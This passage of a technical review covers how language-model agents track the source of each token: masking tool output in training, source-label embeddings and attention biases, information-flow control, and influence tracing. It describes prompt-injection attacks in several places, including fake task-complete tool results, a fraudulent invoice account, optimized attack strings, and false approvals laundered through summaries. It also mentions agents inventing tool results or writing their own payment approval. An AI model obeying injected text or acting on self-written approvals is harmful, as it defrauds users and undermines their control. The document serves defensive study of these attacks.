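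The company behind Cursor trains its coding model this way, or at least with the same aim. Cassano and Rush explain in *Training Composer for longer horizons* that including the model's own summaries in training lets it learn from runs much longer than its context window.

A shared reward doesn't measure the quality of a summary on its own, though. A good summary scores badly if the agent then makes a careless payment, and a summary that omits the account number may still score well if the agent looks it up again. *RECAP* (2026) therefore adds a separate signal that evaluates the effect of each compaction.

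When a template deletes reasoning, a developer can also choose to keep it during training. Prime Intellect's renderers can override the template to do this. The run then stays a single sequence, but if the finished agent uses a template that deletes reasoning, the model will have trained on contexts it won't see in use.

### Should agents learn to predict tool output?

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training problems, argues strongly for masking tool results. It says that a model trained to predict them learns to invent them, so a web agent may make up a confirmation page instead of opening the real one. The loss keeps falling while this happens, so engineers get no warning.

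Other researchers think that masking wastes information. The result of a command shows what the command did, even when the attempt fails and earns no reward. Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, add a second loss for terminal output:

L = L(sampled tokens) + λ · L(terminal output)

The first term is the usual masked objective, written as a loss. The second is the average of −log p over the terminal's tokens, with λ = 0.05. Because the second term doesn't depend on the reward, the model learns to predict what the terminal returned in both failed and successful runs. Removing the mask in Search-R1 would instead make the training signal on tool output depend on the reward. The second term is the signal that Ortega and colleagues proposed for observations to prevent self-delusion.

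On TerminalBench-2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the second loss raised the share that Qwen3-8B solved on a single attempt from 2.70% to 5.17%. For Qwen3-14B, the share rose from 5.17% to 10.79%. But a model that had first trained on expert demonstrations improved only from 7.64% to 7.87%. When the weight λ was set to 0.2, some runs collapsed, and the model gave commands whose output was easy to predict but useless.

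The method needs a more detailed record of who produced each token than an ordinary mask provides. Shrivastava and colleagues left out the harness's warnings about badly formatted commands because the model memorized them within about 60 training steps. Their software therefore had to separate terminal output from harness text, which a mask would normally both mark as 0.

*Don't Mask the Environment* (Zhang, Makhija and colleagues, 2026) unmasked terminal output earlier, while the model was learning from recorded runs, and then applied ordinary reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of TerminalBench-2.0 tasks solved after both stages.

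| Recorded runs: tokens in the loss | Qwen3-4B, one attempt | Qwen3-8B, one attempt | Qwen3-8B, sixteen attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's tokens only | 5.6 | 12.3 | 23.6 |
| Agent's tokens and terminal output | 7.2 | 11.0 | 27.0 |

Learning to predict terminal output helped the smaller model. The larger model became less reliable on a single attempt but solved more tasks when given several attempts. Zhang and colleagues also found that training only on the agent's tokens left the model worse at predicting terminal output than it was before training.

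They retested ECHO on models first trained on recordings of only the agent's tokens. With ECHO, the smaller model's single-attempt score was 5.9%, close to the 5.6% without it, and the larger model's was 9.6%, well below the 12.3% without it. So the large gains that Shrivastava and colleagues reported may be limited to models with no earlier training on agent runs.

Much tool output, such as the digits of an account number, isn't worth predicting. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) replaces the usual loss, −log p, with 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the token, and drops tokens that the model already predicts confidently. The new loss matters most for unlikely tokens. If p is 0.001, the gradient on the token's logit has size 1 − p, or 0.999, under the usual loss and p(1 − p), or about 0.001, under the new one. Training therefore does little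 to make the model memorize random strings.

The danger described in *What Broke & Why* depends partly on the harness. If sampling stops once the model writes a tool call, the model can't go on to write the result itself. But a model that has learned to predict results could still state one in its reasoning without calling the tool, and a higher score on TerminalBench doesn't rule that out.

### The model never sees the mask

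The mask can be exact because the software that appends each token can record its source. But the mask is a separate list, used only to compute the loss. The model receives only the token IDs, both in training and in use.

A correct mask would therefore differ between the two runs with the account number 4417. It would mark the sentence with ones where the model invented it and zeros where the clerk prefilled it, but the model's input is the same in both runs. A deployed harness could keep the same list of ones and zeros because it assembles the context, but a standard model has no input for it.

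## Building the source of each token into the model

Since 2024, several research groups have built models that, unlike standard ones, receive a source label for every token. The software around the model still has to supply the labels. The designs differ in where the label enters the network and whether the model can ignore it.

### Why ordinary attention has no term for source

A transformer, the type of network used in nearly all current language models, first looks up each token ID in a table and replaces it with a list of numbers, the token's embedding. The token for a digit has the same embedding whether it appears in an email or in the model's own reasoning.

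Attention then moves information between tokens. At each layer, the token at position i has a query vector qᵢ, and each token j that it can read has a key vector kⱼ. The score between them is

aᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

where d is the length of the vectors. A softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

wᵢⱼ = exp(aᵢⱼ) / Σ exp(aᵢₘ), summed over all tokens m that i can read

Token i then receives information from the other tokens in proportion to these weights. Neither formula has a term for who produced i or j. A model can still infer the source, because its layers can carry information from a role tag to the words that follow it. But it has to learn to do so from examples, and models often rely on style instead.

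### One vector for each kind of text

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, gave the model the label directly. They added a small table with four learned vectors, for system instructions, user instructions, third-party data and the model's own output. If token x has the label h, the network receives

E_tok[x] + E_seg[h]

where E_tok is the usual embedding table and E_seg the new one. They adapted the idea from BERT, an earlier language model that used segment vectors to tell apart the passages in its input. BERT didn't generate text, so it needed no vector for output. Wu and colleagues gave output its own type partly because a model's replies can contain instructions too, such as a request for more details, which matter in later turns.

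This comes close to Ortega and colleagues' recommendation to treat an observed token and a produced one as two different symbols. A 4417 with the output vector is a different input from a 4417 with the data vector. The model would still have to learn that the first is poor evidence about the supplier's account. The studies of source vectors discussed here all test resistance to prompt injection, and none tests whether a model learns this.

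Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on ordinary instructions, without examples of attacks. The model resisted 51% of attempts across four kinds of injection when special delimiter tokens marked the data, and 66% with the segment vectors. The largest gain, from 7% to 40%, was against an attack that puts a fake answer to the user's task into the data, followed by a new instruction. This attack imitates a finished assistant turn, so labeling the model's real output should help.

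### Mixed results from other groups

Later studies found that the benefit depends heavily on the set-up. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) trained six models with segment vectors and compared them with models that had only delimiters and a prompt explaining them. On four sets of injections hidden in data, the vectors changed the average attack success rate by no more than about 2 percentage points.

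In *Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning*, Ma, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested long conversations with tools, which are closer to an agent's work. Their attack replaces the last tool result with text that declares the user's task finished and then leads naturally into a new instruction. It succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B 56.7% of the time with ordinary delimiters and 57.5% with segment vectors. Adding examples of the attack to the training data lowered these rates to 4.3% and 3.2%, so almost all of the reduction came from the examples.

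Ma and colleagues suspect that adding the same vector to every token in a segment harms the model's understanding of context. On single-turn tasks, segment vectors reduced attacks but lowered the quality score from 84 to 79. Their design adds a second shift that depends on a token's content and surroundings. Without attack examples, it cut the attack success rate in tool conversations to 44.9%, which is still high.

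In another study, segment vectors mainly reduced refusals of harmless requests. Bolliger and Jäger (2026), in *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to rank instructions on five levels, from the platform's rules down to tool output. When they left out the vectors, the model's average score for resolving conflicts correctly fell only from 71.9% to 67.7%, but its refusal rate on harmless requests rose from 2.4% to 57.6%. They suggest that without the vectors, the model could detect that a passage was delimited but not which level it belonged to, so it refused by default.

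Without the vectors, the model did worse than the original, untrained one when tool output conflicted with the user's message. This weakness matters for agents, and the averages don't show it. But the study covers only one model, with one training run per design. The software also derived each label from delimiters already in the prompt, so the model could in principle have inferred the same information without the vectors.

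Researchers who piloted such designs in 2026 have also informally reported only small gains over baselines. One plausible reason is that pretraining has no source labels, and by the time fine-tuning introduces them, the model can already infer a role from style. If the label and the style always agree in the fine-tuning data, training does little to make the model use the label.

### Stronger signals

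Zverev and colleagues' own design, ASIDE, leaves the embeddings of instructions unchanged and rotates those of data by 90 degrees. To do this, it splits each data embedding into pairs of numbers and changes every pair (x₁, x₂) into (−x₂, x₁). For example, (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3), which has the same length but is at a right angle to the original. The rotation is fixed, so it adds no parameters, though the model must still learn what the rotated embeddings mean.

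The researchers used the test from their earlier work to measure how well models separate instructions from data. The test places a short extra request in either the instructions or the data. ASIDE raised the score by 12 to 44 percentage points over models with delimiters. On one of the four sets of hidden injections, the attacks' average success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9%, and on another from 45.6% to 28.1%, although none of the training data contained attacks. Mistral 7B had the largest gain in separation, but the share of extra requests it carried out when they appeared in the instructions fell from 45% to 25%.

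To check that the rotation was responsible, Zverev and colleagues gave only the injected words the embeddings used for instructions, without changing the text. The model then obeyed the injections almost twice as often. Because the wording was the same, the increase shows that the model was using the rotation as a label.

They also trained linear probes to tell instructions from data at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B. With segment vectors, the probes were perfect at the first layer but did no better in later layers than on an ordinary model, so the label can apparently fade. With the rotation, the probes stayed more accurate throughout.

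Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, deal with this by supplying the label again at every layer. Each layer has its own small table with one vector per label, and the network adds the vector for a token's label to that layer's input. With three labels, this adds about 400,000 parameters to Llama 3.1 8B, an increase of 0.005%.

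They tested the design against an attack that uses the model's weights to search for a 100-token string that makes the model obey an injection. The table shows how often the attack succeeded against models trained on pairs of good and bad answers to injected prompts.

| Model | Delimiters | Vectors at the input | Vectors at every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 29.1% | 46.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.0% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
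| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.0% | 4.0% | 2.8% |

Simple handwritten attacks succeeded at most 0.5% of the time with any of the three methods, so a developer who tested only these attacks would have seen no difference between the methods.

These designs treat the model's own output differently. ASIDE labels tokens as instruction or data and has no label for output. Kariyappa and Suh label the model's response but rank it lowest, below untrusted data. This hardly matters in their tests, because each conversation ends after one response, but in an agent the model's plans would get the lowest rank.

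### Four rings and a bias on attention

All these methods add information that the network may or may not use. Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, also change the attention formula itself, so that the label has an effect wherever the model reads untrusted text. They give each token one of four labels, which they call rings:

| Ring | Text |
|---|---|
| 0 | The system prompt |
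| 1 | Tokens the assistant generated earlier |
| 2 | User input and other permitted content |
| 3 | Untrusted content from outside |

The label enters the network in two places. The first is a learned vector for each ring, as in Wu and colleagues' design, but multiplied by a learned number α:

E_tok[x] + α · E_org[r]

Here r is the ring, E_org is the table of ring vectors, and α starts at 0.1. The next step in the network rescales its input to a standard size, so a ring vector much smaller than the token's embedding would have little effect. Training can raise α to counteract this.

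The second is a bias on attention. A table B has one number for each pair of rings, and the score becomes

aᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d + B(rᵢ, rⱼ)

where rᵢ is the ring of the token that is reading and rⱼ the ring of the token it reads. The same table applies in every layer. At the start of the second training stage, all entries are 0 except B(1,3) and B(2,3), which are −δ, a large negative number. The first makes it hard for the assistant's tokens to read untrusted text. The second closes a detour, since user text that comes after an untrusted document could otherwise pick up its content and pass it on to the assistant. The system prompt needs no such entry because it comes first, and tokens can't read ahead.

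That last assumption fails for models that accept system messages mid-conversation, such as Claude Opus 4.8. Under this table, a system message placed after an email could read the email freely, and the assistant could then read the system message.

As an invented example of how the bias works, suppose the invoice agent is about to write the account number in its payment call and has only three earlier tokens to read. Each token's score comes from its content, and δ is 5.

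| Earlier token | Ring | Score | Weight without the bias | Weight with the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the user's request | 2 | 2 | 21.2% | 49.5% |
| In the model's reasoning | 1 | 2 | 21.2% | 49.5% |
| In the email | 3 | 3 | 57.6% | 0.9% |

Without the bias, the email's weight is e³ / (e² + e² + e³), or 57.6%. With it, the email's score drops from 3 to −2, and the weight becomes e⁻² / (e² + e² + e⁻²), or 0.9%.

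Zhang and colleagues describe the bias as an architectural guarantee, but a finite δ only reduces the weight on untrusted text. Because the bias applies to each token separately, 1,000 email tokens that each scored 3 would together still get 90% of the weight. A δ of 20 would reduce their share to almost nothing, but then the model could hardly read the email. The paper leaves δ as a setting to tune, and training adjusts the table further.

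### Two stages of training

Zhang and colleagues add the rings to existing models. In the first stage, they train the model on about 105,000 conversations, academic questions, mathematics problems and coding tasks, with ring labels. One additional loss pushes the vectors for rings 0 and 2 towards a right angle, and another makes the ring 0 vector longer than the ring 2 vector.

The second stage uses 60,200 examples, of which about 24,000 contain an injection. For those, the target is the answer Claude gave when it saw the task without the injection. When the researchers skipped the first stage, the models resisted attacks just as well, but a judge preferred the trained Llama 3 8B's answers over the original model's only 28.7% of the time, compared with 48.8% after both stages.

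The main comparison is with a model fine-tuned for the same purpose but without the rings. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded. The first row uses the same kind of task as the training data, and the next four use other tasks. In the last two rows, the attacker had access to the model's weights and used them to optimize the attack.

| Test | Original model | Fine-tuned, no rings | With rings |
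|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, familiar tasks | 32.5% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, classification | 21.3% | 2.3% | 0.03% |
| Llama 3 8B, second classification set | 24.1% | 8.6% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B, mathematics tutoring | 17.2% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B, classification | 43.6% | 17.8% | 0.03% |
| Llama 3 8B, GCG attack | 50.7% | 3.2% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, NeuralExec attack | 48.4% | 19.7% | 1.6% |

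Fine-tuning alone accounts for most of the improvement on familiar tasks. The rings matter more on unfamiliar tasks, and most against NeuralExec. Both optimized attacks searched for a single string that would work across many prompts. An attacker who tailored a string to each prompt, as Kariyappa and Suh did, might do better.

The models mostly kept their general usefulness. In a comparison where 50% means parity with the original model, the versions with rings scored 48.8% for Llama, 60.9% for Qwen2.5 7B and 42.7% for Mistral. Fine-tuning without the rings gave 58.1%, 60.7% and 28.0%, so adding the rings lowered Llama's score but reduced Mistral's loss.

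Setting the bias to zero in the finished Llama model raised attack success on familiar tasks from 0.7% to 72%, more than twice the original model's rate. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the bias provides most of the resistance to attacks. That is true of this model, but it was trained with the bias in place and may never have had to learn another way to resist. The fine-tuned model without rings did learn another way, from the same kind of examples. Zhang and colleagues also didn't test a model with the bias but no ring vectors, so it isn't clear what the vectors contribute.

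### 9902 under the ring system

In the invoice run, the account number is in an email from outside the company. The simplest policy that Zhang and colleagues suggest would put the whole email in ring 3. The bias would then hide both any injected command and the account number the agent needs. They acknowledge this and recommend finer rings for applications that have to act on outside data, such as separate rings for trusted and untrusted documents. But if the developer moves invoices to ring 2 as permitted content, fraudulent invoices will move there too.

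This dilemma didn't arise in the training data because, in the examples with an injection, only the injected words were in ring 3 and the rest of the document was in ring 2. A real application couldn't separate them this way without first finding the injection. The same problem affects a test in which the rings blocked every jailbreak in a set (jailbreaks are prompts meant to draw out harmful answers). The researchers put the jailbreaks in ring 3 and the legitimate task in the other rings, so a model that ignored everything in ring 3 would have scored perfectly. None of the tests measures whether a model can still find a needed fact in ring 3.

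Suppose that the bias is weak enough for the agent to read the account number anyway. In step 7 it writes 9902 into its summary. The model generated these tokens, so they belong to ring 1, and B(1,1) is 0. If the digits in the summary score 3, those in the email also score 3 and the user's request scores 2, the weights for the next step are:

| Earlier token | Ring | Weight with the bias |
|---|---|---|
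| In the user's request | 2 | 26.8% |
| 9902 in the email | 3 | 0.5% |
| 9902 in the summary | 1 | 72.7% |

The same digits, which a stranger chose, go from having almost no influence to having most of it. Compaction removes the email and leaves only the copy in ring 1.

The new label is correct about who produced the tokens, and the agent needs a route like this to make the payment. But the bias was supposed to limit the email's influence, and it does so only while the model reads the email itself. An injected command can take the same route. If the model notes in its reasoning that the email contains a request to forward the inbox, that note is also in ring 1. Zhang and colleagues saw that untrusted content could travel through the user's text and blocked that path with B(2,3). They can't block the path through the model's own text the same way, because a negative B(1,1) would keep the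 model from using its own reasoning.

They don't discuss copied text, and none of their tests follows an agent through a series of tool calls. Wu, Zverev, Kariyappa and their colleagues likewise tested only single exchanges and left longer ones to future work. Ma and colleagues did use conversations with several tool calls, but they always put the attack in the last tool result, so the model never had to work from its own copy of an earlier attack. For a label to follow the digits into the summary, the software would have to trace content through copies, which is a separate problem from labelling who produced each token.

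### Who assigns the labels?

In all these designs the software chooses the label, so the model's information about a token's source is only as good as the software's. Zhang and colleagues argue that an application already has the information to label text as coming from the system prompt, the assistant, the user or an outside document. The source is less clear for several kinds of text in an agent's context.

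A model with rings could tell apart the two runs containing the sentence about account 4417 if the harness put the model's invented sentence in ring 1 and the clerk's prefill in ring 2. But software that labels text by turn would put both in ring 1, because both are in the assistant's turn.

The model would also have to learn how to use the difference between text it sampled and text others put in its turn, and training hasn't taught it that. The assistant replies in the second stage came from Claude or a public dataset, but they were labelled ring 1 because they were assistant text. The model therefore learned to associate ring 1 with anything in the assistant's turn, whether or not it had sampled the text itself. A developer could teach the distinction by training on the model's own runs, with some sentences replaced by prefills and labelled as such.

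A summary could get any of several labels. The model sampled it, which suggests ring 1. If the developer sends it back as an ordinary message, it would go in ring 2. A cautious developer might choose ring 3 because the summary contains text from an email, but the agent would then have trouble reading its own notes.

Ring 2 also mixes sources by design, since it holds the user's words and any outside data the developer trusts. The order record in the invoice run would probably go there, although a tool produced it. The ring therefore shows how far the developer trusts the text but not who produced it. Separate labels for producer and trust would record both, and Zhang and colleagues' design could accommodate them because the number of rings isn't fixed.

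The case where an agent writes its own user message should be easier. If the model samples "yes, go ahead and pay" in its own turn, a harness that takes its labels from the sampler will put those words in ring 1, even if they sound like the user. A harness that infers labels from the tags in the text would wrongly label the line as the user's if it had sent the line back as a user message.

Even with the right label, this model might not treat the line differently from a real approval. The bias is zero for both rings, so the assistant can read either kind of text freely. Only the ring vectors distinguish them. One of the two additional losses pushes the vectors for rings 0 and 2 apart, but neither does this for rings 1 and 2. The second stage of training teaches the model to ignore commands in ring 3. To make the model wait for the user, a developer would need examples in which the same "yes"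 appears in ring 1 and in ring 2, and the model pays only when it appears in ring 2.

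## Tracing text that the agent copied, reworded or summarised

Once the model has copied 9902 into its summary, the ring label on the digits no longer shows that the sender of the email chose the number. To check the account before paying it, the software needs to know the content origin of the digits as well as their producer. It can carry a label with the text at every step, or estimate afterwards which earlier text the model relied on.

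### The least trusted label wins

Security researchers have carried labels along by rule since the 1970s, under the name information-flow control. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, adapted the method to agents. In its simplest form, every piece of data is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and anything made from several pieces gets the least trusted of their labels. If z comes from x and y, then

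ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y)

where ⊔ picks the less trusted label, so T ⊔ U = U. A language model could have used any part of its context, and nobody can say exactly which, so the rule counts everything in the context as an input.

Suppose the developer of the invoice agent marks emails as untrusted and the company's order records as trusted.

| Step | New text | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | System text and the user's request | T | The developer and the user count as trusted |
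| 3 | The model's reasoning and its call to the email tool | T | The model has read only trusted text |
| 4 | The email | U | Anyone could have sent it |
| 5 | The call to look up the order | U | The model has read the email |
| 6 | The order record | U | An untrusted call selected it |
| 7 | The summary | U | The model has read the email |
| 8 | pay(1240, 9902) | U | The summary is in the context |

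Once the agent reads a single email, everything after it counts as untrusted, even a record from the company's own database. Costa and colleagues describe a policy that allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the decision to take it and all of the action's arguments are trusted. Under that policy the software would block step 8, which is what the company wants if a fraudster sent the invoice. But it would also block a payment to an account named in a signed contract if the agent had opened a newsletter earlier.

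A label can instead list everyone who might have written part of a text. The join of several labels is then the union of their lists, so the summary's label would name the email's sender, the purchasing department, the user and the developer. This comes closer to recording content origin, but the list includes everyone whose text the model has read, whether or not the model used it.

Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) studied this spread of labels, known as label creep, in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. They simulated random tasks of up to 20 tool calls, divided among several agents, without running a language model. Their labels marked sensitive data but spread by the same rule. Labels spread less when agents could pass results directly to one another than when results had to travel through other agents. Across nine layouts, the share of possible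 direct links that a layout included had a correlation of −0.96 with the share of tool calls that ended up labelled. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents also helped. Even the ideal layout for each task, which directly linked exactly the agents that needed each other's results, did not stop the spread. Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems also need a way to remove labels.

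### Keeping the email away from the planner

The usual way to limit label creep is to keep untrusted text out of the context of the planner, the model that decides which tools to call. Willison proposed such a design in 2023, and two systems from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, build on it. When a tool returns untrusted text, the harness stores it in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. A second model, which has no tools, can read the variable and answer questions about it, and its answers go into new variables.

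CaMeL's planner writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. Before each tool call, the software checks where the data in the call came from. The program makes the flow of data explicit, though *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that Python's dynamic types and exceptions make strong guarantees difficult. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), CaMeL's plan can't depend on what the tools return. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built, is more flexible because its planner may open a variable, but the context then takes on the variable's label.

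FIDES could handle the invoice like this:

1. The planner calls the email tool and receives a variable name in place of the email's text.
2. It asks the second model to extract the amount and the account, which go into two new variables.
3. It looks up the order and receives the record in full, because both the record and the call are trusted.
4. It asks the second model whether the two amounts match, and restricts the answer to yes or no.
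5. It opens the answer. If the answer is yes, it calls the payment tool with the names of the two variables, and the harness fills in 1240 and 9902.

The planner never outputs 9902, and the software tracks which variable supplied the digits. The yes-or-no answer comes from untrusted text, but it carries only one bit, so FIDES lets a developer allow the agent to act on it. A deceptive email could make the answer wrong, but it couldn't use that bit to give the planner a new command.

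The account is still untrusted. If the policy covers the arguments of a call, the software stops the payment and somebody has to check the account. If it covers only the decision to call the tool, the money goes to the fraudster. Costa and colleagues' tests used this looser kind of policy.

They tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of tasks each design completed when nobody was attacking.

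| Design | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with labels and checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

With labels alone, the ordinary agent lost most of its usefulness in banking and Slack, and FIDES recovered part of the loss. FIDES did worse in travel, where the policies already allowed many tools in untrusted contexts and GPT-4o had trouble using variables correctly. Kolluri and colleagues say such defenses reduce the number of completed tasks by up to 30%, but the drop in banking and Slack here is larger.

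In return, the checks stopped every attack. Without them, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. However, Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted whenever some attack in the benchmark used it, so no attack could arrive through a trusted field. A developer has to label fields without knowing which ones attackers will use. The formal guarantee covers only direct flows of data, so someone who can watch which tools an agent calls may still learn a little about the data behind its choices.

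Kolluri and colleagues think counting completed tasks undervalues these systems, because an ordinary agent often needs a person's approval for every consequential action. Their successor to FIDES, called PRUDENTIA, gives the planner the labels and policies so it can plan around them. With OpenAI's o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of the AgentDojo tasks without human approval. FIDES completed 50.1%, and an agent that needed approval for every consequential action completed 24.3%.

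PRUDENTIA can also prompt the user to endorse a piece of data, and if the user agrees, its label changes to trusted. If an email contains ten items for a to-do list, one endorsement can replace ten approvals. In the invoice run, the user would have to decide whether the email came from the supplier, and could phone the supplier to find out. But an endorsement covers everything in the variable, so any command injected into the email would become trusted too.

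### Estimating influence afterwards

Labels would spread less if they depended on what the model used instead of everything it read. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests soft labels, which measure how much information an output carries about each input. Costa and colleagues describe another method, in which the software estimates which messages influenced a reply and then has the model write the reply again from those messages alone. The new reply needs only those messages' labels, even if the estimate was wrong about the first reply, because the model wrote the new one without reading the other messages.

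Other methods leave the run alone and trace its output later. Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026), in *Tokengeist*, start from a phrase in one of the model's turns and work backwards:

1. A scoring method rates how much each earlier sentence influenced the phrase. The simplest one averages the model's attention weights.
2. Each earlier turn gets the score of its highest-scoring sentence, and the program keeps the three best turns.
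3. If one of these is a user or system turn, the trace stops there.
4. If it is an assistant turn, the program repeats the process to find what influenced that whole turn.
5. If it is a tool result, no model wrote it, so there is no attention to read. The program follows a fixed link to the assistant turn that called the tool, then traces that turn.

The trace goes back at most eight levels. The program then removes weak links. From any turn v, it keeps a link to an earlier turn u only if

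s(v, u) ≥ 0.85 · s*

where s(v, u) is the link's score and s* is the score of the strongest link from v. If the strongest is 0.10, the others need at least 0.085.

In Tang and colleagues' example, an airline's agent tells a customer that travel insurance will cover a full refund. Scoring the earlier turns once points to the result of the cancellation tool, which doesn't mention insurance. The recursive trace leads to an earlier turn in which the agent had decided that the customer was eligible, and from there to the illness the customer had described and a booking record that listed the insurance. A single round of scoring missed this evidence because the model could rely on its own earlier conclusion when it wrote the final sentence, without returning to the evidence. Tang and colleagues call this provenance collapse.

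The test covered 3,970 phrases from 685 conversations and used four small open-weight models to compute the scores. Recursion raised source recall, the share of original sources the trace found, from 11–38% to 82–94%. On the longer conversations, the fixed link from tool results to calls added at most 4 percentage points by itself, while recursion added 33 to 71. Recursion also helped a scoring method that compared only the meanings of sentences and used nothing from inside a model.

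Language models wrote the reference graphs that define the correct answers. Four models annotated each phrase independently, and people only reviewed 100 of the first model's graphs and settled the 1.1% of cases where no two annotations matched. The scores therefore measure agreement with other models' annotations of the source, which may differ from what caused the model to write the phrase. For the longer conversations, GPT-4.1 had written the agent's turns, so the scores came from a different model reading the transcript. The results were similar when Tang and colleagues had the scoring models regenerate the turns themselves.

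"Source" also has a narrow meaning here, because source recall counts only the endpoints of a trace. Without compaction, a trace of 9902 in the invoice run should lead to the email, then to the call that fetched it, and finally to the user's request. Source recall would count only the request, but an investigator would need the email, since the digits came from there. The call and the request explain only why the email was in the context. A separate score for finding all the relevant turns, which also penalizes irrelevant ones, rose from about 24% to about 70% on the longer conversations with attention-based scoring.

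A source can influence the agent without leaving any text to trace. For example, an email might persuade the agent to use a different payment tool without any of the email's words appearing in the tool call. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, stresses that unsafe behavior can come from influence as well as from content. In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai, Wen and Tang (2026) present NeuroTaint, an auditing program that looks for both. It first compares the wording and meaning of the source with the tool call. If it finds no match, it removes or replaces the suspected source and checks whether the agent would still have made the call.

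Cai and colleagues built 400 test scenarios, on which NeuroTaint found 93.5% of the real flows, and 92.1% of the flows it reported were real. Its F1 score, which combines these two measures, was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES. The comparison is somewhat unfair to FIDES, which is designed to block actions during a run. FIDES can detect that a web page came before a report, but not whether the report used the page.

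### A model that cites its own sources

The model could also state its sources as it writes. In *TRACER* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a model answers questions about images using tools and adds a record to each sentence of its answer. The record names a tool result, the evidence in it, and the sentence's relation to that evidence: quotation, compression or inference. In the invoice run, a record might give the email as the source of 9902 and quotation as the relation. If the model wrote a total that it had added up from three items and a delivery charge, the relation would be inference.

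A checker then tests whether the tool result exists, whether it contains the evidence, and whether the evidence supports the sentence in the stated way. During reinforcement learning, an answer gets no reward if any record fails, even if the answer is accurate. The reward is also higher for answers that use a larger share of the tool results the model requested.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B this way. After supervised training on example records, 77.5% of its provenance records were traceable, and reinforcement learning raised this to 93.6%. The model answered 78.2% of questions correctly, compared with 70.9% for a version trained to use the tools but not to cite them. It also made fewer tool calls (3,486 versus 4,949).

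A record that passes the check shows that the source supports the sentence, but not that the model used the source. Yu and colleagues partly addressed this when building their training data, though not for a deployed model's records. They removed each cited piece of evidence and discarded the example if the answer and its records stayed the same.

### Three account numbers and an amount

A few variants of the payment call show that the methods fail in different ways. In the last row, the agent has read only the company's own records, which contain no account, and the model makes one up.

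| Text in the call | Label rule | Estimate of influence | Model's own citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9902, from the email | Untrusted | Probably finds the email | The email, which a program can confirm |
| A contract's account, after reading an unrelated email | Untrusted | Probably finds the contract | The contract, which a program can confirm |
| 1240, in both the email and the order | Untrusted | May find either source | May name either source, and both pass |
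| 4417, invented | Trusted | Names some source anyway | Has no real source to name |

The last row shows a serious gap in the label rule. The rule treats the model's output as at least as trustworthy as its inputs, so a number that the model invents after reading trusted text counts as trusted. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that these defenses don't protect against hallucinations. With its default settings, Tokengeist always keeps the strongest link, so it would also give a source for 4417, even though the number isn't in that source. Requiring a citation works best here, because a program can search the cited source for the digits.

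The amount appears in both the email and the order, so a test that removes one source at a time may miss the influence of both. If the auditor blanks out 1240 in the email, the agent can still take it from the order, and vice versa. The figure in the call may stay the same each time, and the auditor could conclude that neither source mattered.

Rules have an advantage against attackers that better estimates won't remove. If the initial labels are right and the software enforces the policy, an attacker can't get past it by rewording the email. An estimate can overlook a source, and an attacker can look for wording that makes this happen. Errors also add up across steps, so if each step of a trace has a 95% chance of being right, a five-step trace is right about 77% of the time. It therefore seems sensible to let rules decide what to block and to give the estimates to whoever decides whether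 to lift a block. An investigator looking into a past payment needs a guarantee less, and can open the suggested email to check whether it contains the account number.

### When the source text is gone

Compaction makes estimates much harder because the remaining text lets a trace follow 9902 back only to the summary. If the developer sent the summary back as a user message, Tokengeist would stop there and treat the summary as an original source. Tracing 9902 further back requires the old messages. Tang and colleagues leave persistent memory and multi-session histories to future work.

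A label can remain after the source is lost if the software saves it with the new text. In *The Misattribution Gap*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an agent stores an untrusted document in one session and retrieves it in another. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues hadn't designed for this situation, lost the document's label in 101 of 110 cases, and all 101 attacks succeeded. When Ahad and colleagues saved the label in the same database entry as the document, the software blocked 107 of the 110 attacks.

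Losing track of where text came from also leads people to blame the wrong component. In 64 cases where a stored document had caused an agent to break a rule, an automated method for finding the cause attributed the violation to the model every time. A company that responded by retraining the model would leave the document in its database, and the problem would come back.

Sometimes the harness discards the record of who produced each message just before summarizing. In *Compaction Laundering*, Dabirsiaghi (2026) tested how nine coding harnesses summarize material that contains a false approval. Five of them convert the conversation to plain text first, and 87% to 100% of their summaries presented the approval as the user's own instruction. The other four keep each message's role in a separate field. Their summaries often included the approval too, but attributed it to a document and never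 presented it as the user's instruction.

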